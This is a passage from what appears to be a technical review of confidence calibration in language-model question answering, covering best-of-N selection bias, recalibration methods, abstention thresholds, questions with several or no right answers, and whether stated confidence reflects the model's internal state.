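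Ben-Haim objects to this remedy because a decision maker may have no basis for the prior probabilities. A business choosing among unique projects often has none. The developer of a question-answering system has an easier task, because they can check how often winners with a given score were right on past questions with known answers.

### Three kinds of calibration

The scores in the five-year example are right on average but not calibrated. A year that scores 0.30 is right 20% of the time, whether or not it wins. Whether calibrating the scores would solve the problem depends on what "calibrated" means for a list.

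Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, distinguish three definitions of calibration for programs that sort items into categories. For a list of candidates, let $S_i$ be the score of candidate $i$, let $Y_i$ be 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if not, and let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score.

*Calibration of the top answer* considers only winners. Among all winners with a score of 0.6, 60% should be right:

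$$P(Y_w = 1 \mid S_w = s) = s$$

*Calibration of each score taken singly* ignores which candidate won. Among all candidates in position $i$ with a score of 0.6, 60% should be right:

$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid S_i = s) = s \quad \text{for every } i$$

*Calibration of the whole list* compares questions on which every score is the same. Among all questions with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first candidate should be right 60% of the time, the second 30% and the third 10%:

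$$P(Y_i = 1 \mid S_1 = s_1, \dots, S_N = s_N) = s_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

Calibration of the whole list implies the other two. The full list of scores determines the winner, and given that list, the winner's chance of being right equals its score. This holds for every list, so it also holds on average over all lists with the same top score. The same argument works if the program uses another rule, such as returning the second-highest candidate, provided the rule depends only on the scores.

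Calibrating each option's score separately doesn't guarantee that the top score will match how often the top option is right. Silva Filho and colleagues construct 40 cases, each with three options, where every option's score is calibrated on its own. In 20 of these cases the top score is 0.4, but the top option is right in only seven, or 35%.

If a model's top answers are calibrated, the winner's score is correct on average over all questions with that winning score, but it may be badly wrong for a reader who also sees the answer. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, give the example of a program that makes two diagnoses equally often, always with 60% confidence. One diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the other 100% of the time. The program is therefore right 60% of the time overall and its top answers are perfectly calibrated, even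 though 60% is the wrong confidence for every patient once the diagnosis is known.

They found a similar pattern in an image classifier. When its confidence was between 50% and 60%, its overall accuracy closely matched its average confidence of 54.5%. But within that range, it was right about 20% of the time when it chose one category and about 90% when it chose another.

A reader who sees all the scores can therefore take the winner's score as its chance of being right only if the whole list is calibrated. According to Gupta and Ramdas, however, calibrating the whole list, or checking that it is calibrated, becomes infeasible with as few as four or five options. A developer would need many questions with nearly the same scores in every position. Four separately scored candidates, each of which can fall into any of ten bands, have 10,000 possible combinations.

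### When the winner's score is too low

The error can also run the other way. Suppose that exactly one of two candidate years is right, and that a model gives each year a score of either 0.6 or 0.4:

| Scores | Share of questions | Winner's score | Winner is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4, in either order equally often | 50% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 25% | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 25% | 0.4 | 50% |
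| All questions | 100% | 0.55 on average | 60% |

Each score is calibrated on its own. Over 100 questions, 100 candidates score 0.6, and 60% of them are right (35 of the 50 from the first row and 25 of the 50 from the second). Another 100 candidates score 0.4, and 40% of them are right (15 from the first row and 25 from the third). But the winner is right 60% of the time, while its score averages 0.55.

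The winner's score is too low because it leaves out the evidence in the rival's score. A year that scores 0.6 is right 70% of the time against a rival that scores 0.4, but only half the time against a rival that also scores 0.6. Normalizing corrects tied scores to 0.5 each but leaves 0.6 and 0.4 unchanged, so the average is still 0.55.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) examined 113 combinations of a model that writes answers and a model that scores them. The scores had ordinary calibration on individual answers, but when the program picked the best of 16 answers to each question, the winner's score was overconfident in 111 of the combinations. With a scoring model of 9 billion parameters and 32 candidates per question, winners with scores between 80% and 90% were right only 78% of the time.

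A developer can detect this problem by computing ECE and Brier score on the winners alone, which *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) calls best-of-N ECE and best-of-N Brier score. ECE computed over all the candidates can look excellent even when the winner's score, which users see, is wrong.

### Choosing with one score and reporting another

A program can also discard the winning score and ask the model about the chosen answer again. Ren and colleagues tested this in 2023, on models that are now old. Their method has four steps:

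1. The model samples four answers, and the program removes duplicates.
2. The program presents the answers as a lettered list with "none of the above" as an extra option, and chooses the answer whose letter has the highest probability, ignoring the extra option.
3. The program computes P(True) for the chosen answer in a new prompt.
4. The program subtracts the probability that "none of the above" received in step 2.

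Ren and colleagues argue that listing the candidate answers as lettered options works well for choosing one, because the model can compare them. However, they argue that the resulting score depends on which other answers are listed, so it is hard to compare across questions.

The table shows their results on TruthfulQA, in percent. The second measure, which they call calibration-AUC, is the AUROC of the chosen answers. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, and a score of 50 is no better than guessing.

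| Method | PaLM 2: accuracy | PaLM 2: calibration-AUC | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: calibration-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered comparison | 58.3 | 53.2 | 72.2 | 48.0 |
| Each answer alone | 59.1 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 48.5 |
| Choose by comparison, then score alone | 58.3 | 73.8 | 72.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, minus "none of the above" | 58.1 | 75.3 | not available | not available |

For PaLM 2, scoring the chosen answer again clearly improved on the comparison score. It improved much less on scoring every answer alone, which was slightly more accurate. When Ren and colleagues measured accuracy as the system withheld more of its least confident answers, the full method and scoring alone were about equal, with areas under the curve of 58.1 and 58.2. For GPT-3, comparison chose better answers, but none of the scores distinguished the chosen answers that were right from those that were wrong. Kapikiran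 and colleagues' more recent result with GPT-4.1, described earlier, falls between the PaLM 2 and GPT-3 results.

Scoring the winner a second time can reduce selection bias. If the model rescored the winner in the five-year example with a new random error, the new score would average 0.20, the correct value. But this works only if the new error is independent of the old one. A model that has wrongly learned 1980 as the answer will probably score it too high in both the comparison and the second prompt.

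In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how serious this can be. They simulated assigning refugees to cities and set up the simulation so that no plan could raise employment above the level of random assignment. A standard method that uses the same predictive model to choose a plan and estimate its benefit still estimated gains of about 60%. They also prove that large false gains are possible even when separate models choose and evaluate the plan and the models are accurate and well calibrated on past data. This is because the models can share systematic errors, and the choice favors plans that look good because of those errors. Checking against real outcomes avoids the problem. For a question-answering system, this means comparing the winning answers with known answers.

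Asking the same model to check its answer also works much better on some questions than others. Phalod had older open models choose the multiple-choice option whose text had the highest average log-probability, then computed P(True) for that option. For Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.886 on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. With a 10% error rate allowed, the system could answer 46% of the questions, up from 1%.

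On TruthfulQA, the same model's AUROC rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. AUROC fell from 0.614 to 0.494 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 0.562 to 0.363 for TinyLlama, whose wrong answers tended to score higher than its right ones after the check. Phalod suggests that the check may detect weak reasoning but not fluent falsehoods, though the two question sets differ in other ways. Using the summed log-probability instead of the average gave Qwen2.5-7B an AUROC of 0.742 on TruthfulQA without a second call. In some cases the check improved AUROC but worsened ECE or the Brier score, so its result still needs calibration before a reader can use it as a probability.

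### Recalibrating the winner's score

The most direct remedy is to measure how often winners are right and correct the score to match:

1. Run the whole system, including the choice among candidates, on held-out questions with known answers.
2. Record each winner's score and whether it was right.
3. Fit a function that turns the score into a probability of being right.
4. Apply the function to the winners on new questions.

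A common choice for step 3 is *Platt scaling*, which fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(a + b\,\text{logit}(s)\bigr), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Temperature scaling is the special case in which $a$ is zero. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.65 and a score of 0.6 becomes 0.43. Platt scaling can therefore move a score from above 0.5 to below it, which temperature scaling can't.

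*Isotonic regression* is more flexible. It fits steps that never go down as the score rises. *BAS* (2026) applied it to single answers to the SimpleQA questions. Several models had an ECE of 0.60 to 0.90 before the fit, which reduced the ECE to a few hundredths in most cases. For GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small set of held-out questions was enough to get most of the gain.

The held-out questions must go through the same selection as the later ones. *StartLux-Decision* notes that the same score can correspond to different accuracies under different selection methods. A function fitted to single answers doesn't correct for selection, and one fitted to the best of 4 answers may be wrong for the best of 32. In the paper's tests, fitting the function to winners chosen by the intended method reduced the error without retraining the models.

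Recalibration can't make a poor score informative. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), one model's written confidences on medical exam questions ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. Temperature scaling narrowed them to about 0.50 to 0.62, but the system got no better at deciding which questions to decline.

A function of the winner's score alone also leaves out the other candidates' scores. In the example with two years, it gives 63% for a winning score of 0.6 and 50% for 0.4. Both are correct on average, but for a winning score of 0.6, a function that also used the runner-up's score could give 70% when the runner-up scored 0.4 and 50% when the two years tied.

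### Combining several reports

*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, August 2026) uses the other candidates' scores to compute the winner's score, then recalibrates it. The method asks a model the same question with five prompts that range from very cautious to very confident. Each reply contains an answer and a written confidence.

The program first puts the five confidences on a common scale. A reply of 80% may mean more after a cautious prompt than after a confident one, so each prompt $\ell$ gets its own correction $b_\ell$:

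$$\tilde{q}_\ell = \sigma\bigl(b_\ell + s\,\text{logit}(q_\ell)\bigr)$$

It then adds up the evidence for each answer $a$ in the set $A$ of different answers, and for a *null state*, which means that none of them is right:

$$\alpha(a) = \frac{\eta}{|A|+1} + \sum_{\ell:\,a_\ell = a} w_\ell\,\tilde{q}_\ell, \qquad \alpha(\varnothing) = \frac{\eta}{|A|+1} + \beta_0 + \gamma \sum_\ell w_\ell\,(1-\tilde{q}_\ell)$$

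Here $w_\ell$ is the weight of each prompt, η is a small amount of starting evidence shared equally among the possibilities, and $\beta_0$ and γ control how much evidence goes to the null state. The program fits all these settings on questions with known answers. Dividing each α by the total gives scores that sum to 1.

Suppose three replies give 1980 with corrected confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two give 1982 with 0.7 and 0.5. If every weight is 1, η is 0.3, $\beta_0$ is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the evidence is 2.4 for 1980, 1.3 for 1982 and 1.05 for the null state. The scores are 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22, so 1980 wins.

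In the last step, the program applies Platt scaling to the winner's score. Xu and colleagues explain that the score of 0.51 measures how strongly the replies support 1980 compared with the other candidates, and that it may not equal the fraction of winners with that score that are correct.

The tests covered three sets of arithmetic word problems and three small open models from 2024. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the last step reduced the winner's ECE from 0.428 to 0.028. Since 89% of the answers were right, an ECE of 0.428 had to come mainly from scores that were much too low rather than too high. Across all nine combinations of model and problem set, ECE ranged from 0.071 to 0.428 before the last step and from 0.018 to 0.059 after it. The last step didn't change accuracy, because it comes after the answer is chosen.

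The written confidences contributed less. Xu and colleagues tried a version that ignored them, counted the answers with a weight for each prompt, and then applied the same last step. Its ECE ranged from 0.015 to 0.050 and was lower than the full method's in four of the nine combinations. The full method was at most one percentage point more accurate. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by counting answers and recalibrating the winner's share.

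Comparisons with other methods unfairly favor DirEAG because the other methods didn't get the final recalibration. Even so, plain self-consistency with five samples did better for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K (92.7% accuracy, ECE 0.017). On GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers, it was more accurate than DirEAG (55.9% against 44.6%) but much worse calibrated (ECE 0.213 against 0.056).

### Thresholds for abstaining

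A threshold is also a form of selection, even with only one candidate. Suppose a year's true chance of being correct is 0.20, its score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the system answers only if the score is above 0.30. According to a calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the scores that pass are too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations, so their mean is about 0.35.

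*Certified by Abstention* (2026) studies thresholds that come with a guarantee. The developer sets a maximum error rate for accepted answers and a small probability of exceeding it, and a program uses problems with known answers to find a threshold that meets these limits. The guarantee assumes that later answers resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so it no longer holds if the system starts picking the highest-scoring of several attempts.

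In the experiments, thresholds set on unselected answers rarely let the error rate exceed the permitted level, mainly because the system usually accepted no answers. Setting the threshold on answers selected in the same way restored the guarantee. With 32 attempts per problem, however, the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers in three of the four main test conditions. For several of the scores, the accuracy of the selected answer also peaked at a small number of attempts and then fell, and no choice of threshold can correct this.

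*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) tested whether a better score would let a system answer more questions safely. Qwen3-14B gave one answer to each question, and the program showed it only if its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold, set at 0.65 in one test and 0.85 in another. The estimate was either the model's P(True), the same score after Platt scaling on 500 trivia questions, or the output of a *learned selector*. The researchers made the selector by training a copy of the model on 8,000 of the original model's answers, labelled right or wrong, and then recalibrating the selector's scores on the same 500 questions.

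The table averages the two thresholds. Points per question follow the scoring rule described earlier, in which declining to answer earns zero.

| Score | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answered | Points | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong among answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −0.229 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
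| Learned selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration turned a loss into a small gain by making the system decline far more often. The learned selector then ranked answers better, raising AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852, which let the system answer more questions with fewer errors. Using the same 8,000 labels only to rescale P(True) gained nothing. The selector and recalibrated P(True) differed most at the threshold of 0.85, where recalibrated P(True) accepted only two of 2,000 answers and the selector accepted about a fifth.

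Neither score was reliable on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. At the threshold of 0.65, at most about 35% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 63% were wrong with recalibrated P(True) and 46% with the selector, so declining every question would have earned more points. Grading errors may explain part of this, because *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also reports a human review in which 19 of the 75 NQ-Open responses checked were right but had been marked wrong. With those labels corrected, the selector still scored slightly below zero. Both scores had been calibrated on trivia questions, and a system needs new held-out examples for each new kind of question.

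## What happens when several candidates are right, or none is?

Making the candidates' scores sum to 1 assumes that exactly one candidate is right. This works for an actor's birth year if the right year is among the candidates, but it fails when a question has several right answers or when none of the candidates is right.

Let $Y_i$ be 1 if candidate $i$ is right and 0 if not, and let $K$ be the number of right candidates on the list. Then

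$$\sum_i P(Y_i = 1) = E[K]$$

Accurate per-candidate scores sum to 1 on a list with one right answer, to 2 on a list with two, and to 0 on a list with none.

Suppose a user asks for a European Union country that borders both France and Germany. Belgium and Luxembourg are both right. Switzerland borders both countries but isn't in the EU. A model that knows this might give these scores:

| Candidate | Scored alone | Normalized |
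|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Luxembourg | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| Switzerland | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If the program returns Belgium, one of several correct answers, with a confidence of 0.49, the user will think the answer is as likely wrong as right. A model that split its probability almost evenly between 1980 and 1982 for an actor's birth year would produce the same score. A low top score can therefore mean either that the model can't identify the right answer or that it has identified several.

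Self-consistency has the same problem. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (February 2026) illustrates it with two questions, each of which a model answers correctly 18 times out of 20. When the question is what the active ingredient in Tylenol is, all 18 correct answers are acetaminophen, a share of 0.9. When the task is to name an over-the-counter headache drug, 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen, so the shares are only 0.3 and 0.6.

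When samples are split among several right answers, a wrong answer can also win a vote. If a model names Belgium in 30% of its samples, Luxembourg in 30% and Switzerland in 40%, a plain vote returns Switzerland, even though Belgium and Luxembourg are both right and together make up 60% of the samples.

Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that P(True) and written confidence can in principle avoid this problem, because they concern whether an answer is right, not how likely the model is to write it. They tested GPT-3 on questions such as "Name any prime number below 208". The probability of the answer had a Brier score of 0.374, worse than the 0.341 for giving every answer the same confidence. Written confidence, after training on other arithmetic problems, reached 0.220, but a trained version of P(True) scored 0.337, only slightly better than giving every answer the same confidence.

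### Questions with one, two, four or six right answers

The February 2026 study introduced MACE, a set of 12,000 questions about awards, political offices, regions, numbers, rivers and languages. Every question asks for one answer, but may have one, two, four or six right answers, with a quarter of the questions in each group.

For every topic except numbers, the researchers took facts from Wikidata, a public database, removed obscure or badly recorded entries, and had ten experts check the rest. They often controlled the number of right answers by changing a range in the question while keeping the topic and wording the same. For example, if an award goes to one person a year, asking for a winner from a four-year period gives four right answers, and asking about a single year gives one. Any right answer missing from the answer list would be marked wrong, so the researchers used only awards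 with a single winner each year and no gaps in the records.

The study tested 15 ways of measuring confidence on nine models from 2024. Some methods used the probabilities or the variety of the model's answers. Others asked the model to write a score, as in top-k prompting, or to check its answer in a second prompt. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns show discrimination, because the study measures calibration with AUROC, which is a measure of discrimination.

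| Method | Average score, one right answer | Average score, six right answers | AUROC, one right answer | AUROC, all questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score for one answer | 94.8% | 92.3% | 0.584 | 0.558 |
| Top-k prompting | 81.9% | 56.9% | 0.607 | 0.484 |
| Self-consistency | 51.3% | 35.9% | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| P(True) with other candidates in the prompt | 88.1% | 87.8% | 0.760 | 0.711 |

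The model's accuracy rose from 48.0% on questions with one right answer to 61.7% on questions with six, while its confidence fell. Top-k scores fell the most, although the prompt didn't ask for them to add up to 1. On the mixed questions, top-k scores ranked answers slightly worse than chance.

The average top-k score got closer to the model's accuracy as the number of right answers increased, going from 34 points too high with one right answer to 5 points too low with six. This happened because splitting confidence among the right answers lowered scores that had been too high. A developer who looked only at the averages could mistake this for better calibration.

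P(True) scores hardly fell, because the model judges one proposed answer and doesn't have to choose between correct ones. Their AUROC still fell by about as much as self-consistency's. The scores didn't rise when accuracy did, so they didn't reflect that the questions had become easier.

The effect was greater in larger models. When the number of right answers rose from one to six, self-consistency fell by 15.4 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 5.6 points for the 8B version. The researchers suggest that a larger model can produce more of the right answers, so its responses alternate among more of them.

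### Adding up the probabilities

The researchers' remedy is *Semantic Confidence Aggregation* (SCA). The program samples 20 responses and adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to them:

$$\text{SCA} = \sum_{i=1}^{20} p(s_i)$$

The full method first groups responses with the same meaning and drops groups with a low total, but leaving out these steps made almost no difference. Each repeat of a response adds to the sum, so the sum can exceed 1 and isn't a probability.

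On the mixed questions, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767 for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.753 for self-consistency, the best of the 15 existing methods. SCA also scored highest for most of the other models the researchers tested, but for Qwen2.5-32B it scored 0.738 and P(True) scored 0.770. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, which mostly have a single listed answer, SCA scored lower than self-consistency (0.756 compared with 0.780).

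A short calculation suggests why the gain is small. If each answer has only one wording, the average SCA score is $20\sum_s p(s)^2$, where $p(s)$ is the probability of answer $s$. Suppose a model answers Belgium 40% of the time, Luxembourg 40% of the time, and spreads the rest evenly over 20 other answers. Its average score is 6.4. If it gives the year 1980 in 40% of its answers and spreads the rest evenly over 60 other years, the average is 3.3. Self-consistency is 0.4 in both cases, so SCA is more informative here.

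A model that writes Belgium half the time and Luxembourg the other half gets an average of 10, and so does one that splits evenly between 1980 and 1982. No score based only on these probabilities can distinguish the two cases, so a program needs other evidence, such as a separate check of each answer. SCA also gives only one number per question, so it can't re-rank the candidates.

### When the split is uneven

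The Belgium example assumes that a model divides its probability equally between right answers. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested this on Jev and two similar models, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. One question asked whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the models had to choose every passage that supported the answer. Two of the ten passages did, each giving one player's birth date. All three models gave more than 0.90 to Rubin's passage and less than 0.10 to Sharapova's.

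Across three datasets, the highest-scoring right choice was on average 55 to 74 percentage points above the lowest-scoring one. Some right choices may deserve higher scores than others, so Munot also gave the models five identical copies of one right choice. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring copies still averaged 17 to 79 points. The d1 and GPT-6 models picked the first copy in at least 76% of cases.

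A low score in a list doesn't show that a candidate is wrong. One way to check is to remove the top-scoring candidate and ask again. When Munot did this, the average probability of the next right choice rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71.

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each choice often gave worse results than scoring the choices together in a list. Munot looked for the threshold that most often accepted every right choice and rejected every wrong one. The best thresholds did this for 34–64% of questions with list scores and 24–54% with separate scores. Separate scores were worse in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

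The tennis question suggests one reason, which is that separate scores need a question that makes sense for each candidate alone. Neither birth date answers the tennis question by itself. When Munot asked whether Sharapova's passage "supports the answer", the models gave "yes" a probability of at most 0.14. When asked instead whether the passage had information that answers part of the question, they gave "yes" a probability of 0.52 to 0.96.

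### Not knowing what the question means

A question can also seem to have several right answers because it is ambiguous. If two actors share a name, a model may know that one was born in 1980 and the other in 1982, but not which one the user means. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, call this *denotational uncertainty*, and use *epistemic uncertainty* for not knowing the answer to a clear question. With $q$ as the question and $d$ as a possible meaning, the probability of an answer $a$ is

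$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

If the user is equally likely to mean either actor, 1980 gets a confidence score of 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though the model is certain of both birth years.

Cole and colleagues had PaLM, a Google model from 2022, restate an ambiguous question in a clearer form before answering. They sampled ten responses and used the share that matched the model's most likely answer as its confidence. On clear questions, this share and the answer's probability had similar AUROCs (0.830 and 0.843). On ambiguous questions, the share had the higher AUROC (0.821, compared with 0.731). They counted an answer as right if it fitted any meaning of the question, whereas a user with one meaning in mind would be stricter.

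The best method for identifying ambiguous questions with PaLM was right 58% of the time, only slightly better than the 53% from calling every question ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, someone who asks where the World Cup will be may want the country or, if they live there, the cities.

The newer method in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) measures how much each part of a question adds to the uncertainty about its meaning. It separated ambiguous from clear questions in the same dataset better than the methods it was compared with. Uncertainty about a question's meaning and uncertainty about its answer need different responses. Looking up the answer helps when the model lacks it, but when it is unclear which actor the user means, the model should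 respond with a clarifying question or give both years.

### When the right answer is missing

Suppose an actor was born in 1982, but the list of candidates contains only 1980 and 1990. The model scores each year separately and gives 1980 a confidence of 0.20 and 1990 a confidence of 0.05. Normalizing these scores to sum to 1 changes them to 0.80 and 0.20, so the program returns 1980, a wrong year, with high confidence.

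Models that have to choose from such a list behave similarly. When Munot removed every correct option, Jev and d1 still answered every time, and their top choice had an average probability between 0.49 and 0.87. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *When No Answer Is Correct* that models answering questions about videos were almost as confident without the correct option as with it.

Letting models reject the whole list helps, but they don't do so reliably. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the right option from 1,118 mathematics questions and told nine models to abstain if no option was right. A right answer earned four points, a wrong one lost one point, and abstaining earned nothing. The models chose a wrong option 9.9–52.2% of the time.

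Some of these mistakes might come from not knowing the answer, so Kim and Jung also looked at just the questions that a model had solved in all three earlier attempts. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. Changing the penalty hardly affected the results for the six models they tested this way. Telling the models that there might be no right option had a larger effect, lowering Gemini 3.0 Flash's error rate from 31.2% to 9.1%.

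How often a model chooses "none of the above" depends on how plausible the other options are. In Munot's tests, the three models chose it 93–100% of the time when the other options came from unrelated questions. When the options were legal articles that might have been violated in a court case but weren't, they chose it only 7–37% of the time. A model's own list of candidates is probably closer to the second case, because the wrong answers seemed plausible to that model.

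Models can choose "none of these" even when one of the options is right. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, compared two formats for questions about long passages, including some questions with no right option. In the first format, several questions shared one list of options, and the instructions allowed the model to answer "none". In the second, each question had its own options, including "none of these". Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 28% of the unanswerable questions in the first format and 12% in the second, but the share of answerable questions it rejected rose from 14% to 27%. Ten of the eleven models rejected more answerable questions in the second format.

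Training involves a similar trade-off. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, trained Llama 3 8B on questions with a "none of the above" option. The model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% on questions where that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% on questions where it was wrong.

Asking the model to check every option is another partial remedy. In the video tests, step-by-step checking raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-VL correctly chose "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%. It also lengthened the average response from about 8 tokens to more than 1,000, and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 67.0% to 63.9%.

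### Normalized or separate scores?

A developer can usually decide whether to normalize by asking if one candidate being right would make the others wrong. If the actor was born in 1980, 1982 must be wrong, so normalizing makes sense. Belgium being right doesn't make Luxembourg wrong, so their scores shouldn't have to sum to 1. DINCO applies the same test automatically when it leaves out answers that don't contradict each other.

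| Question | Scores to use |
|---|---|
| One right answer, certainly on the list | Normalized |
| One right answer, possibly missing from the list | Normalized with a "none of the above" entry, plus the winner's score alone |
| Several answers may be right | Separate, without normalizing |
| The question has several meanings | Settle the meaning first, then use one of the rows above |

In the second row, the separate score helps catch a wrong candidate that scores high in the list. If 1980 gets 0.80 in the list but only 0.20 alone, the right year is probably missing from the list, and the program should look for more candidates or decline to answer.

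When several answers may be right but the user needs only one, a program can still use list scores to choose an answer. In Munot's tests, the models ranked every right choice above every wrong one in 52–85% of lists when they scored the choices together, and in 42–76% when they scored each choice separately. The program can then score the chosen answer alone and recalibrate that score before reporting it.

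## What do separate scores tell a reader, and do they reflect the model's own uncertainty?

A list of scores can help a reader decide what to check, because it shows whether the doubt is between two answers or spread over many. But scores can be accurate without describing what led the model to its answer. Experiments from 2026 suggest that written confidence partly reflects an assessment inside the model, but omits much of the information in the model's activations and often barely changes when the answer does.

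### Two lists with the same top score

Suppose a model scores candidate birth years for two actors. For one actor, it gives 1980 a score of 0.5, 1982 a score of 0.45 and 1990 a score of 0.05. For the other, it gives 1975 a score of 0.5 and ten other years 0.05 each. A single overall confidence of 50% for each actor would not show this difference.

| | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.5 and ten at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
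| Margin between first and second | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Chance that one of the top two is right | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.23 | 2.66 |
| Equivalent number of equally likely answers | 2.4 | 6.3 |

*Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives the last row of the table.

If the scores are accurate, the user who gets the short list should look for evidence that separates 1980 from 1982, such as a dated school record. If there is none, the user could report both years, and one of them would be right 95% of the time. The user who gets the long list would learn little from checking the second candidate, which has only a 5% chance of being right. That user should look up the birth year from scratch, or use 1975 if a guess is good enough.

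The short list is more doubtful by margin and the long list is more doubtful by entropy, yet both top answers have the same 50% chance of being right. A small margin means that a slight error in the scores could change which year comes first, but the top year isn't necessarily less likely to be right. A system that accepts answers only above some margin could therefore accept 1975 and reject 1980 for no good reason.

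*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tested using the margin to decide which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. It used three pairs of open models, with small models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and large ones of 3 to 4 billion, and questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The margins came from the probabilities of answer letters, not from written scores. Passing on the half of the questions with the smallest margins, rather than a random half, raised accuracy by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on sorting texts by topic.

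On a test of knowledge and reasoning, only one of the three pairs gained, by 1.1 points. Small margins were barely better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model would correct (AUROC 0.51). Even on the 20% of these questions with the largest margins, the small models were wrong 63–86% of the time. The study mainly compared margin-based selection with random selection, so it doesn't establish that the margin works better than the top score alone.

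Margins also weren't comparable across languages. When half of all questions went to the larger model, the share sent from each language differed by up to 30 percentage points. Sending the same share from every language removed this gap and usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Readable, predictive and faithful scores

Three claims about a list of scores are easy to confuse. The scores may be *readable*, meaning a person can quickly see the alternatives and how they compare; *predictive*, meaning they indicate which answers are likely to be right; or *faithful*, meaning they reflect the state of the model that produced the answer.

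Scores can be easy to read without being faithful, since a program could print random numbers in the same format. Scores that predict correctness can also be unfaithful. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simulation in which question difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1 and each answer is right with a probability of one minus the difficulty. A score equal to this probability ignores the answer completely, yet it has an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A separate program could produce such scores from the question alone, without access to the model.

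Faithful scores can also be wrong. If a model has firmly learned the wrong birth year, a confidence of 98% would be an honest report of its state and a poor guide to the truth. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) therefore measures faithfulness without asking whether the answer is right. For a response with $L$ statements,

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |\text{dec}(s_l) - \text{conf}(s_l)|$$

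Here $\text{dec}(s_l)$ is how decisive statement $s_l$ sounds to people, and $\text{conf}(s_l)$ is the model's intrinsic confidence in it. If a model writes that an actor was "almost certainly" born in 1980, with a decisiveness of 0.95, but its intrinsic confidence is 0.5, then $F$ is 0.55. That is close to the paper's 0.5 baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

This measure requires a definition of intrinsic confidence. It could be the share of sampled answers that say 1980, a token probability, or a reading of the model's activations. These can disagree, as generator–validator disagreement shows. *SelfReflect* (2025) uses the distribution of answers the model could give. It tested whether 20 models could summarize this distribution in words, including which answers are most likely, and reports that explicitly drawing samples makes a faithful summary possible. A list of scores written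 without sampling may not reflect the distribution.

### Do models act on their confidence?

If confidence inside a model is more than a by-product, changing it should change what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models decline to answer. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. The experiment had four phases:

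1. The model had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the option's probability after temperature scaling, then asked in a separate prompt for a written confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model answered the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers altered Gemma's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text, to raise or lower its confidence.
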